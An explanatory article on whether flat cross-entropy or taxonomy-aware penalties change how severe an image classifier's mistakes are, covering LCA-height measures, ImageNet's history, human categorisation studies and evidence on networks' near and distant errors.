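# Flat and taxonomy-aware penalties in image classification, and whether they change how severe the mistakes are

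## What does ImageNet training penalise, and how can a mistake's severity be measured?

Image classification is the task of assigning a photograph to one class from a fixed list. The best-known list, from the ImageNet challenge, has 1,000 classes, including husky, beagle and motorcycle. Engineers train a classifier on labelled photographs by adjusting it to reduce its loss, a number calculated from each answer. The standard loss is flat, meaning that it depends only on the probability the model gives to the labelled class. Taxonomy-aware losses and decision rules add information about how the classes are related, usually from a tree in which husky and beagle both sit under dog while motorcycle sits under vehicle.

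Most people would rank classification mistakes in a similar order of severity. Wu, Tygert and LeCun (2017), in *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically*, argued that confusing a sheepdog with a skyscraper should be penalised more than confusing it with a poodle, since sheepdogs and poodles are both dogs. Testing whether ordinary training already respects that order, and whether adding a taxonomy helps, requires an exact account of what the ordinary loss penalises and a measure of severity.

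### Cross-entropy and the sense in which it is flat

A classification network ends in one number per class, a score $z_k$ of any size. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Every $p_k$ is then positive and together they add up to 1. The label enters as a one-hot vector $t$, a list with a 1 at the labelled class and a 0 at the other 999. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, sums $-t_k \ln p_k$ over all classes. The zeros remove every term but one, and what remains is minus the logarithm of the probability of the labelled class $y$:

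$$L = -\ln p_y$$

A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69, and 0.01 costs 4.6.

Suppose the photograph shows a husky. One model gives husky 0.4 and beagle 0.6, so it answers "beagle". Another gives husky 0.4 and motorcycle 0.6, so it answers "motorcycle". Both have a loss of $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$, because the loss depends only on the probability given to husky. If each model instead gave husky 0.6 and the other class 0.4, both would answer correctly, and their losses would again be equal, at 0.51. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) describes the combination of one-hot labels and cross-entropy as agnostic of the relationships between classes.

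The loss acts on the network through its gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change that training makes to each score. Since $L = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$, differentiating takes one line. The first term contributes $p_k$, and the second contributes 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

Training moves the scores against this gradient. In the first model, it raises the husky score and lowers the beagle score, each with strength 0.4. In the second, it lowers the motorcycle score with the same strength. The penalty is flat in the sense that training lowers a wrong class's score with a strength equal to that class's probability, however closely the class is related to the true one.

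The push on a wrong class is stronger when the model gives that class a higher probability. If a model gives a photo of a husky 0.6 for husky, 0.3 for malamute and 0.1 for truck, the push on malamute is three times the push on truck. When a model mostly confuses lookalikes, most of its training therefore goes into separating them. The formula covers only the final scores. All the classes share the layers underneath, so a change that lowers the score for beagle may also lower the scores for other breeds. Any such effect comes from the network and the photographs, since the loss contains no term for it.

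### Why cross-entropy is nonetheless a sound choice

On a single photograph cross-entropy is indifferent to where the leftover probability goes. Over many photographs it isn't.

Take all the photographs that look just like a given one, and let $q_k$ be the share of them that carry label $k$. The average loss over this group is $-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$. Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits it in two:

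$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k + \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The first part does not depend on the model. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $q$. The average gradient, $p_k - q_k$, is also zero at that point. So with unlimited data, a network flexible enough to fit it minimises cross-entropy by predicting the true probability of each class given the image.

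If 60% of the photographs in such a group are labelled husky and 40% malamute, a model that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to those labels has an average loss of 0.67. An overconfident model that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.98. A model that assigns 0.6 to husky, 0.1 to malamute and 0.3 to truck averages 1.23, because the 0.3 on truck leaves only 0.1 for malamute when that is the label. The loss has no term for the resemblance between huskies and malamutes, but the ideal model learns it from the labels of similar photographs.

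This is a strong argument for leaving the loss alone, but it has limits. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, and the challenge's training set holds about 1.3 million photographs, so a large network can come close to zero training loss by putting nearly all the probability on each photograph's label. How it distributes the leftover probability on new photographs depends on how it generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover. How much two classes look alike in photographs is also not the same as how severe it is to confuse them. Even with perfect probabilities, there is still a choice of which class to name. The most probable class minimises the chance of an error, but another class may have the lowest expected severity. The minimum-risk rule names that class and requires no change to training.

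### WordNet and the making of ImageNet

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) built *ImageNet* on the hierarchy in WordNet, a dictionary-like network that groups words of the same meaning into "synsets" (synonym sets) and links them by relations. The most useful relation for building a hierarchy is "is a". A husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and the chain continues up through canine, carnivore and placental to mammal. Another branch runs down from vehicle through craft, watercraft, sailing vessel and sailboat to trimaran. The team aimed to illustrate most of WordNet's around 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 photographs each.

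For each synset, the team searched for the synonyms on several image search engines. Because the engines capped the number of results, the team also added words from the parent synset ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one in ten results showed the right object, so paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read a definition of the synset and voted on whether each image contained the object. Distinctions low in the tree are hard for people too, so the number of votes required depended on the synset. Two votes in favour and none against made the team 97% confident that an image showed a cat, but only 83% confident that it showed a Burmese cat.

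A check of 80 synsets at each depth of ImageNet's mammal and vehicle branches found that 99.7% of the photographs were correctly labelled. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets by August 2014.

By "ImageNet", most researchers mean the subset of 1,000 classes that the organisers chose for that yearly competition. No synset in the subset is an ancestor of another, so there is no general "dog" class for a classifier to choose when it can't identify the breed. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, and they have kept the list fixed since. More than a tenth of the classes are therefore dogs, which gives a classifier many opportunities to confuse similar breeds, such as huskies and malamutes. Standard training uses only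 the list of classes and ignores the tree above it.

### Measuring severity on the tree

The usual measure of severity uses the tree at test time. The leaves of the tree are the classes, and the height of a node is the number of steps on the longest path from it down to a leaf. Any two classes have a lowest common ancestor (LCA), the smallest group that contains both. The LCA height of a prediction is the height of the LCA of the true and predicted classes, and it is 0 when the prediction is right.

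In a small example tree, the root, object, splits into animal and vehicle, and animal splits into dog and cat. Dog contains husky, malamute and beagle, cat contains tabby and Persian, and vehicle directly contains motorcycle and truck. Dog, cat and vehicle have height 1, animal has height 2 and object has height 3. Mistaking a husky for a malamute has a severity of 1, mistaking it for a tabby has a severity of 2, and mistaking it for a truck has a severity of 3.

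This measure gives some odd results. A beagle is as close to a husky as a malamute is, although a malamute looks far more like a husky. Misclassifying a truck can have a severity of 1 or 3 but never 2, because the vehicle branch is shallower than the animal branch and the root's height is measured along the deeper one.

Suppose a classifier labels six of ten photographs correctly. It mistakes two huskies for malamutes, a third husky for a tabby, and a truck for a beagle. The LCA heights of these four mistakes are 1, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 7.

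- Top-1 error is the share of photographs whose most probable class is not the labelled one: 4/10, or 0.4.
- Mistake severity is the mean LCA height over the misclassified photographs only: 7/4, or 1.75.
- Hierarchical distance@1 is the mean LCA height over all the photographs, with right answers counting 0: 7/10, or 0.7.

Hierarchical distance@1 always equals the share of mistakes multiplied by mistake severity, here 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7. Right answers add nothing to the sum of heights, so dividing that sum by the number of photographs gives the same result as dividing it by the number of mistakes and multiplying by the share of mistakes. A model can therefore lower its hierarchical distance@1 by making fewer mistakes, milder ones, or both. Mistake severity measures only how severe the mistakes are on average, so making extra mild mistakes also lowers it.

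Hierarchical distance@k extends the idea to the model's ranking. For each photograph, it averages the LCA heights between the true class and each of the $k$ most probable classes, then averages the results over all photographs. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, give the example of a self-driving car that sees a pole. A top three of pole, lamppost and tree is better than pole, person and building, though both lists put the right answer first. At least $k-1$ of the listed classes must be wrong, so the measure cannot reach 0 for $k$ above 1.

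This measure distinguishes the two husky models. Both have the same loss, and because both give husky a probability of 0.6, their top answer has an LCA height of 0. At $k = 2$, the model that ranks beagle second scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 on that photograph, while the one that ranks motorcycle second scores (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5.

All of these averages count every step up the tree equally, so one mistake of height 3 weighs as much as three of height 1. Nothing in WordNet justifies that weighting. Karthik and colleagues advise reading the scale as roughly logarithmic, because in a tree where every node splits in two, each additional level doubles the number of classes under the common ancestor. A drop of a few tenths in the mean may therefore matter more than it seems to, but the number of classes under a node doesn't measure how much the drop matters to anyone.

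### Hierarchical cost in 2010

Researchers were using LCA height as a penalty for image classifiers' mistakes before deep learning succeeded in vision. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) did so in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, with 9 million ImageNet photographs in 10,184 categories. Their classifiers used hand-designed image features, and either passed them to support vector machines (which learn a boundary between one class and the rest) or searched for the most similar training photographs. Accuracy peaked at 34% on sets of 200 random categories and fell to 6.4% on the full set.

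The 2010 experiments showed that WordNet's tree had much to do with how things look, although linguists had built it to study language. When the team ordered 7,404 categories by their place in WordNet and tabulated which ones the classifier confused, the confusions gathered in blocks, with animals and artifacts as the two largest and smaller blocks inside them. The match was far from exact, and the team reported a good deal of noise. Sets with a lower mean LCA height between their categories were also harder to classify. Accuracy on 200 random categories was more than three times the accuracy on 134 kinds of fungus.

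The same work then weighted mistakes by severity, using a cost matrix that gave the penalty for predicting class $i$ when the true class is $j$. The penalty was the LCA height for that pair, except that a prediction more specific than the label had a penalty of zero, because the 10,184 categories included broad groups as well as their members. The team left training unchanged and chose, for each photograph, the category with the lowest expected penalty. The mean penalty fell for all four classifiers they tried.

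In one example that Deng and colleagues printed, the ordinary rule labelled a whipsnake "sundial", at a cost of 16, and the cost-aware rule labelled it "ribbon snake", at a cost of 3. The label for a pug changed from "mohair" (16) to "puppy" (5), and the label for a shipwreck changed from "iceberg" (17) to "cruise ship" (4). These examples were selected, and Deng and colleagues conceded that the average reductions may seem small. A classifier that is wrong more than nine times in ten also has an unusual number of absurd answers to correct, so the result doesn't automatically apply to accurate modern networks. They also noted a flaw in the distance, which is large between tuna the food and tuna the fish because they sit in separate subtrees, even though they are the same animal.

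### How the ImageNet challenge dropped its hierarchical measure

The first ImageNet challenge, held the same year, scored every entry in two ways. Its rules (ImageNet, 2010) allowed a program up to five labels per photograph and counted only the best one. The organisers allowed five because each photograph had one label but might show several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program could not tell which to name. The flat cost was 0 if the right label was among the five and 1 otherwise. The hierarchical cost was the LCA height of the closest of the five. This is more lenient than hierarchical distance@1, since one close guess is enough for a low score even if the other four are far off. The rules of ImageNet (2011) kept both criteria and divided the height by its maximum.

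From 2012 the organisers used only the flat top-5 error. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that, in practice, entries ranked the same under top-5, top-1 and hierarchical error, and that top-5 error was the simplest and best suited to the data.

The 2010 results let us check two of those three. The table below shows the costs ImageNet published for the best entry, by flat cost, from each of the five leading teams. The last column is our calculation, the hierarchical cost divided by the flat cost. By the identity above, this equals the mean LCA height of the closest guess on the photographs where all five guesses were wrong.

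| Team | Flat cost | Hierarchical cost | Mean height of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-UIUC | 0.282 | 2.114 | 7.50 |
| XRCE | 0.336 | 2.555 | 7.59 |
| University of Tokyo | 0.446 | 3.654 | 8.20 |
| UC Irvine | 0.466 | 3.629 | 7.78 |
| MIT | 0.544 | 4.436 | 8.15 |

Six of the eight teams keep the same rank under both measures. Tokyo and Irvine change places because Irvine made more mistakes than Tokyo, but less severe ones.

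The last column suggests why the two orders agree so well. Excluding one entry that was wrong on 99% of the photographs, the teams' flat costs range from 0.28 to 0.75, a factor of 2.7, while the mean height of a miss ranges only from 7.5 to 8.9, a factor of 1.2. The hierarchical cost is the product of these two numbers, so it ranked entries like the flat cost mainly because the entries differed so much in accuracy.

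That was a reasonable ground for simplifying a contest meant to find a winner, but it is weaker evidence that severity cannot vary or be reduced. The challenge did include a small test of whether severity can be reduced, and the result was discouraging. NEC-UIUC submitted one version of its system optimised for flat cost and another optimised for hierarchical cost. The second lowered the hierarchical cost from 2.1144 to 2.1107, a drop of less than 0.2%, and the flat cost was practically unchanged.

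The 2012 winner, a deep convolutional network from the University of Toronto, had a top-5 error of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. According to Bertinetto and colleagues, its developers reported only flat measures of error, and the deep-learning work that followed did the same.

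## How do people make and weigh mistakes about what they see?

How often people make a mistake is different from how much they mind it, though the two are easy to confuse because people commonly judge some mistakes to be milder than others. People may mix up huskies and malamutes all the time, and huskies and trucks almost never, but this doesn't tell us how much they would mind if somebody called a husky a truck.

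The average cost of a set of answers depends on both:

$$\text{average cost} = \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the share of all photographs that show class $j$ and are classified as $i$, and $C_{ij}$ is the cost of that answer in the cost matrix. If every wrong answer has a cost of 1, the sum is the top-1 error. If the costs are LCA heights, it is hierarchical distance@1.

Suppose someone mistakes ten huskies for malamutes, with a penalty of 1 each, and one husky for a truck, with a penalty of 20. The truck mistake makes up two-thirds of the total penalty, although it happened only once. Counting people's confusions reveals $f$ but not $C$, because a pair can be both hard to tell apart and harmful to mix up, as edible and poisonous mushrooms are. Some researchers use the spread of labels that several people give one picture as a training target, but that spread doesn't reveal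 $C$ either.

### Where trained people go wrong on ImageNet

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) measured how often careful, well-prepared people misclassify ImageNet photographs. Five of the researchers labelled the photographs themselves.

Three of them first went through the top answers that 72 models had given for 40,683 test images and marked each one right or wrong. 18.2% of the test images from ImageNet's validation set had more than one right answer. The team measured multi-label accuracy, which accepts any of an image's right answers.

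All five then trained on 3,000 other images. They practised on difficult groups such as dogs, insects and monkeys, consulted a dog-competition judge, and wrote a guide with entries for 431 classes. For the test, each person labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four members of the team had collected earlier by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. They could use the guide and look at 100 training photographs per class, and they spent a median of 26 seconds per image.

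On the ImageNet images, the labellers' accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 97.2%, and the best model reached 95.5%. Labellers A, B and C had seen the test images while reviewing the models' answers, but then did not look at them for six months. D and E had never seen them and still beat the best model, so familiarity can't explain the result.

The table breaks the ImageNet scores down by type of class. ImageNet has 590 object classes and 410 animal classes, 118 of which Shankar and colleagues counted as dogs. They published the figures for all images and for objects. We estimated the last two columns from those figures and the published accuracy without dogs, assuming equal numbers of images per class.

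| Labeller | All images (%) | Objects (%) | Other animals (%, estimate) | Dogs (%, estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.9 | 97.0 | 89 | 75 |
| B | 94.7 | 98.3 | 94 | 78 |
| C | 96.2 | 99.1 | 97 | 80 |
| D | 95.7 | 98.8 | 94 | 84 |
| E | 97.2 | 98.8 | 98 | 86 |
| Best model | 95.5 | 95.0 | 98 | 92 |

Every person did better than the best model on objects and, by these estimates, worse on dogs. Dogs made up about 12% of the images but between 37% and 63% of each person's mistakes, compared with about 22% of the model's. The estimates are rough, since a single dog photograph changes a figure in the last column by almost a percentage point. But the published averages show a similar pattern. Leaving out the dogs raised the people's accuracy by 1.9 points on average and the best model's by 0.6. To check whether this was just an effect of having fewer classes, the team instead removed 118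 randomly chosen classes, repeating this 1,000 times, and the change was smaller every time.

All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27 images, and 19 of those showed objects.

People's mistakes are therefore concentrated among the classes that look most alike. Shankar and colleagues reported where people went wrong but not which answers they gave instead, so their figures can't be used to calculate how severe human mistakes are. A person who misses a breed has presumably named another breed, given how much trouble the labellers had with fine distinctions. With objects, people without this training also have trouble remembering that a suitable class exists among the thousand. Nobody asked the labellers how much their mistakes mattered.

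### The level at which people name things

Someone who can't tell a husky from a malamute can still see at a glance that either one is a dog. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, explained this kind of gap by arguing that people mainly divide the world at one level of a taxonomy, which they called the basic level. Chair is a basic-level category. Furniture is a broader category whose members have little in common. Kitchen chair is a narrower one, and kitchen chairs share most of their features with other chairs.

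In an experiment by Rosch and colleagues, students wrote names under colour pictures of 54 objects. They chose the basic-level name 1,595 times out of 1,618. Even when a packet contained two kinds of each object, so that "chair" fit both pictures, students used basic-level names for 530 of 540 pictures. They could have used narrower names, since other students who were given those names matched nearly all of them to the right pictures, apart from the fish and some of the trees.

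Another experiment measured how quickly students could match names to pictures. A student heard a name, saw a picture half a second later, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Students took an average of 535 milliseconds to confirm a basic-level name, 591 for a broader one and 659 for a narrower one. The narrower names took longer even though mismatched names and pictures always came from different broad categories, so a student who heard "kitchen chair" never had to rule out a living-room chair.

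The students Rosch and colleagues tested treated tree, fish and bird as the basic level for living things, not maple, trout or cardinal as the team had expected. This suggests that the basic level for most people is probably dog rather than husky, and the team treated dogs as a basic category in its work with children. However, the timing experiment used only fruit and manufactured objects, so the claim that people recognise a husky as a dog before they recognise it as a husky extends the result by analogy.

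In the work with children, experimenters laid out three pictures and asked the child to point to the two that were alike. When two pictures showed the same basic kind, such as two dogs with a car, three-year-olds were right 99% of the time. When the pair shared only a broader group, such as a dog and a fish with a car, they were right 55% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Four-year-olds were right 96% of the time on these broader pairs. Children thus sort by a hierarchy much like ImageNet's from an early age, but they find its middle level easier than the one above.

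### Why a near mistake is often cheap

Rosch and colleagues also asked 200 students to describe the muscle movements they make when they use an object. They counted a movement as shared if at least four of the 20 people given the same word described it at the same point in the same activity. For the six taxonomies of fruit and manufactured things, people shared an average of fewer than 2 movements for a broad category such as furniture, about 18 for a basic one such as chair, and about 17 for a narrower one such as kitchen chair.

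If you mistake a kitchen chair for a living-room chair, you sit down in the same way and nothing goes wrong, but if you mistake it for a lamp, almost none of the movements you would make suit it, even though both are furniture. This is a practical reason to treat near mistakes as mild. It also suggests that severity may not rise in equal steps. In these figures, nearly all the change comes between the basic level and the level above it, whereas LCA height adds 1 for each step up the tree. A measure based on shared movements would treat confusing two kinds of chair as almost harmless and confusing a chair with a lamp as nearly as bad as any other mistake.

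People also extend beliefs from one kind to similar kinds. In *Category-based induction* (1990), Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues studied how readily people extend a property from one natural category to another, such as how strongly someone who is told that grizzly bears love onions comes to believe that all bears do. In their model, an argument is stronger when the premise categories are more similar to the conclusion category, and when the premises better cover the smallest category that contains all the premise and conclusion categories. For one premise and one conclusion, such as huskies and malamutes, that smallest category is their lowest common ancestor.

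The experiments included 36 arguments with premises about two mammals and a conclusion about horses, and 45 with premises about three mammals and a conclusion about mammals in general. People also judged the similarity of all 45 pairs among ten mammals, and the team used those judgements to model how strong the arguments seemed.

If a classifier labels a husky as a malamute, someone who believes the label will still be right to expect the animal to bark, need walks and eat dog food. If it labels the husky as a truck, someone who believes the label will be wrong about nearly everything. Confusing two similar kinds leaves most of a person's expectations true, so most of the actions based on them still work.

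Taxonomic similarity is an imperfect guide to the severity of a mistake because people act on particular properties, and one false belief can matter more than many true ones. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* questions how far the similarity-based account generalises and proposes one based on relevance. If mice have a certain bone, rats probably have it too. But if mice carry a parasite, a cat that eats mice may be more likely to have it than a squirrel that never meets one, although the squirrel is a rodent and the cat isn't. Taxonomic similarity predicts severity well when the action depends on anatomy or general behaviour, and less well when it depends on something that spreads through contact or diet.

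### How people rate mistakes they are shown

A more direct approach is to show people mistakes and ask how bad they are. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five review 676 answers that a large network had apparently got wrong on ImageNet. The panel dismissed 298 of them because the answer was acceptable, the case was unclear or the original label was at fault. It rated 40.7% of the remaining 378 mistakes as major and the rest as minor. For example, it rated calling dough a jigsaw puzzle as major and mistaking a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog, as minor.

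The panel also judged that 78.3% of the mistakes were fine-grained, meaning that the network had confused similar kinds of thing. Only 59.3% of all the mistakes were minor, so at least 19% must have been major despite being fine-grained. But "major" here meant that a person who understands the classes would find the answer obviously wrong, not that the mistake would do more harm.

How obvious a mistake looks also depends on the item, even when the two classes stay the same. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed each of 225 people the output of one invented classifier, which sorted sentences by whether the writer wanted a laptop or a jacket, and asked them to estimate its accuracy. Three of the classifiers were right 73% of the time, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences (such as one asking for pockets and a hood), one on difficult sentences,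 and one on sentences that could have meant either product. The harder the sentences were for people, the less a mistake on them lowered the estimate.

That experiment had only two classes, so the true and predicted classes were the same distance apart on any tree for every mistake, yet people weighed the mistakes differently. A cost matrix can't represent these differences because it has one entry per pair of classes. The task used text, so the size of the effect may not carry over to photographs. The principle plausibly does, since misclassifying a husky is easier to forgive when it was photographed in fog than in full sun.

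Ratings of image descriptions also vary with context. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people scored descriptions differently depending on the kind of error they contained. Seeing the picture made people judge errors of colour and type more severely, but not other errors.

Neither these ratings nor LCA height measures how serious people think it is to confuse one ImageNet class with another. Bertinetto and colleagues used LCA height as their main measure of severity. They also tried the Jiang–Conrath distance, which combines WordNet's tree with the frequency of words in text, and saw no meaningful difference, so their findings are less likely to depend on the exact formula. But both distances use the same tree, so their agreement doesn't show whether people's judgments of severity follow it.

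### Expertise and purpose

The level at which people categorize things depends on what they know. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) compared experts' performance inside and outside their field. Inside it, the experts used narrower names as often as basic-level ones and classified things just as fast at the narrower level.

Rosch and colleagues had come across a similar case by chance. One of their participants, a former airplane mechanic, listed far more attributes for airplanes than the students did and described different movements for different types of engine. He still considered single-engine and twin-engine Cessnas very similar, and airplanes more similar to one another than vehicles in general are. His knowledge gave him useful distinctions lower in the taxonomy without rearranging it. He was only one participant, but his case suggests that expertise can leave a taxonomy intact even if it changes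 how serious a mistake at each level is.

Experts on dog breeds, such as breeders, confuse huskies and malamutes less often than other people do, but they probably mind more when somebody else confuses them. The second claim is an inference, because these studies of expertise measured naming, speed and the features people listed, but not how serious people thought a mistake would be.

The same mistake can be more or less serious to one person depending on the purpose. Confusing a husky with a malamute hardly matters when someone is sorting holiday photographs, but if they enter a husky as a malamute in a breed register, they make the kind of mistake the register exists to prevent. A single tree can serve both purposes if each level has its own penalty. The penalty below "dog" would be close to zero for the photographs and high for the register.

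## Do networks trained with the flat penalty make wild mistakes?

A network trained with cross-entropy mostly confuses similar classes, even though cross-entropy penalizes calling a husky a truck no more than calling it a malamute. A minority of its mistakes look absurd.

### How near mistakes arise without a taxonomy

The last layer of a network calculates each class's score from a list of features, numbers that reflect how strongly the layers below respond to things such as fur or wheels. If $h$ is that list for one photograph and $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$, the score is $z_k = w_k \cdot h$, leaving out a constant. One training step of size $\eta$ on this photograph changes the weights by $\eta\,(t_k - p_k)\,h$. On a second photograph, with features $h'$, the score of class $k$ then changes by

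$$\Delta z_k = \eta\,(t_k - p_k)\; h \cdot h'$$

The product $h \cdot h'$ is large when the two photographs share strong features and zero when they share none.

Suppose the only features are fur, pointed ears and wheels. A husky photo has the values (1, 1, 0), a malamute photo (1, 0.8, 0) and a truck photo (0, 0, 1). If the network gives husky a probability of 0.4 and the step size is 0.1, one training step on the husky photo raises the husky score by 0.12 on that photo and by 0.108 on the malamute photo, and leaves it unchanged on the truck photo. Training on huskies therefore also makes the network more likely to label malamutes as huskies, until training on malamute photos lowers their husky score and the network develops features that separate the breeds. This example covers only part of the process, because real training changes the features as well as the weights.

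Ambiguous photographs have a similar effect. When a picture doesn't settle the breed, the labels that share the probability usually belong to lookalikes.

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) tracked which classes AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the 2012 challenge, confused during training. After one pass through the training photographs, its confusions already fell into broad groups such as natural objects and artifacts. Subgroups appeared after the second pass, and by the end most confusions were within narrow groups. The team also trained a simple classifier on each layer's features. Features from the early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the finished network did, but fine distinctions required the deeper layers.

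The shared features come from the photographs and only partly match the taxonomy. In GoogLeNet, a deeper network, Alsallakh and colleagues found units that responded mainly to wheeled vehicles. Some of these units also responded strongly to mammals, because they detected a pose common to both groups. For other groups, such as devices, the researchers found no unit that distinguished the whole group from other classes.

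They then gave GoogLeNet the same test photographs in greyscale. Precision for the fruit group (the share of "fruit" answers that really were fruit) fell by 60 percentage points, and precision for dishes of food fell by 67. The network confused food with tableware, cookware, fungi and fish. Precision for wheeled vehicles, which come in many colours, fell by only 3 points. So a network whose mistakes are normally close to the right answer can make much wilder ones when a feature it relies on is missing.

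### How near the mistakes are, compared with chance

Alsallakh and colleagues tabulated the confusions of several publicly available networks on ImageNet. More than 98% fell within two groups of classes, natural objects and artifacts. Each group contained smaller groups, and the grouping matched WordNet's.

The 98% needs a baseline, because with only two large blocks, many mistakes would fall in the right one by chance. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) counts 410 classes of organisms, 522 of artifacts and 68 others. A wrong class drawn at random would therefore fall outside the right block about half the time, compared with fewer than 2% of the networks' mistakes.

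The 161 "superclasses" defined by Peychev and colleagues allow a finer comparison. Each one groups classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. The largest has 31 members, so a random wrong answer would fall in the right superclass at most about 3% of the time. Across the 962 models they studied, confusions within a superclass accounted for up to 88% of the mistakes on organisms and up to 50% of those on artifacts. These figures exclude answers that correctly name something else in the picture.

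LCA heights are harder to compare with chance, because Bertinetto and colleagues charted the heights for random pairs of ImageNet photographs but didn't publish the averages. The distribution was substantially different from that of the networks' mistakes. They did publish averages for a small network trained with cross-entropy on two other test beds. Mistake severity was 6.97 on tieredImageNet-H, which has 608 ImageNet classes in a WordNet tree of height 13, and 2.43 on iNaturalist-19, which has 1,010 species in a biological tree of 8 levels.

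The network's mistakes are supposed to be mostly near, yet their mean severity is almost 7 out of 13. ImageNet's hierarchy may be part of the reason. Alsallakh and colleagues noticed that it puts "fruit" and "edible fruit" in different branches from the root, so confusing two similar fruits can count as one of the worst possible mistakes. Biological taxonomies have fewer oddities of this kind.

Even on a biological tree, though, the average can obscure a mix of near and distant mistakes. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) reports on a flat-trained network that misidentified 67 of 219 test images of diatoms, a kind of microscopic alga. In 45 cases it named another species of the same genus. Only four more mistakes were within the right family or order, and the other 18 were more distant, including three outside the right biological class. The sample is small,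 but it suggests that when this network is wrong, it usually picks a very close relative and otherwise often picks a distant one.

### Did severity fall as networks improved?

Bertinetto and colleagues compared well-known ImageNet architectures from several years, plotting each one's top-1 error and the distribution of its LCA heights. The error fell sharply, but the distribution hardly changed. They concluded that the newer networks made fewer mistakes, but that a mistake was as likely as before to be absurd.

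This claim is about the share of mistakes that are severe. A network that makes half as many mistakes, with the same distribution of severity, also makes half as many severe ones. The chart does show that higher accuracy alone had not made the typical mistake milder, at least as measured by LCA height against ImageNet's single labels.

### Mistakes that are really faults in the labels

Those single labels seriously weaken the measurement. In one photograph that Peychev and colleagues reproduce, an ox stands near a barn and a fence. All three are ImageNet classes, but the label is "ox". A network that answers "fence" has named something in the photograph, yet it gets a large LCA height because an animal and an artifact share an ancestor only near the top of the tree.

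Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, measured how common such cases are. They took 10,000 validation images, ten per class, and collected possible labels from the top five predictions of ten models. Paid annotators first judged whether each label fitted the image. Other annotators then saw the most likely labels together, chose one for each distinct object, and identified the main object.

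More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the labelled one. The models' top-1 accuracy was about 10% lower on images with several objects, but the gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues counted the name of any object in the image as correct.

The wild-looking confusions often came from these images. The team sorted the classes into 11 broad groups and compared how often a standard network, ResNet-50, confused two groups with how often objects from both appeared in one photograph. The two patterns matched closely. Some confusions between distant classes are therefore probably correct labels for a different object in the photograph.

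Confusions between similar classes can also come from faulty labels. ImageNet's original annotators saw one proposed label at a time and didn't know what the other classes were. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated that procedure, annotators accepted another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images. No model they examined did much better than chance at telling apart certain pairs, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", perhaps because the photographs of the two classes had been mixed up from the start.

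Annotators also judged the models' wrong answers. More accurate models gave fewer answers that hardly any annotator would accept, which suggests they made fewer blatant mistakes. But the annotators were not experts and may have accepted a wrong dog breed as readily as the right one.

### What experts made of the remaining mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues' panel avoided that problem by checking each answer in detail. The panel mainly studied ViT-3B, a network with three billion parameters. Google had trained it on a huge private collection of images before fine-tuning it on ImageNet, where it reached 89.5% top-1 accuracy. The panel used the roughly 20,000 validation images that already had several approved labels.

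Of the 676 apparent mistakes, 221 were answers that no earlier model had given. All five panel members judged each one, using a written guide to the classes and other photographs of the same class, and discussed every case on which they disagreed. In one case, the network answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no obvious sign that it was a taxi. A panel member recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, and found the same model and licence plate. The panel accepted the network's answer or rejected the original label in 140 of the 221 cases. After a second review, which covered all the remaining mistakes, the panel had dismissed 44% of the 676.

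The major mistakes, about 40% of those that remained, come to roughly 150 images in 20,000, or fewer than one in a hundred.

The panel sorted the mistakes by likely cause as well as by severity:

| Kind of mistake | Share of ViT-3B's mistakes |
|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | 64.0% |
| Naming a similar class for something that has no ImageNet class | 14.3% |
| Relying on surroundings or other misleading cues | 13.8% |
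| Failing on an unusual example of the class | 7.9% |

An example of the second kind is a photograph labeled "syringe" in which the most prominent subject is a chinchilla. The network predicted "hamster", the closest available class to chinchilla. "Hamster" is far from "syringe" on the tree, although the network came close to identifying the animal.

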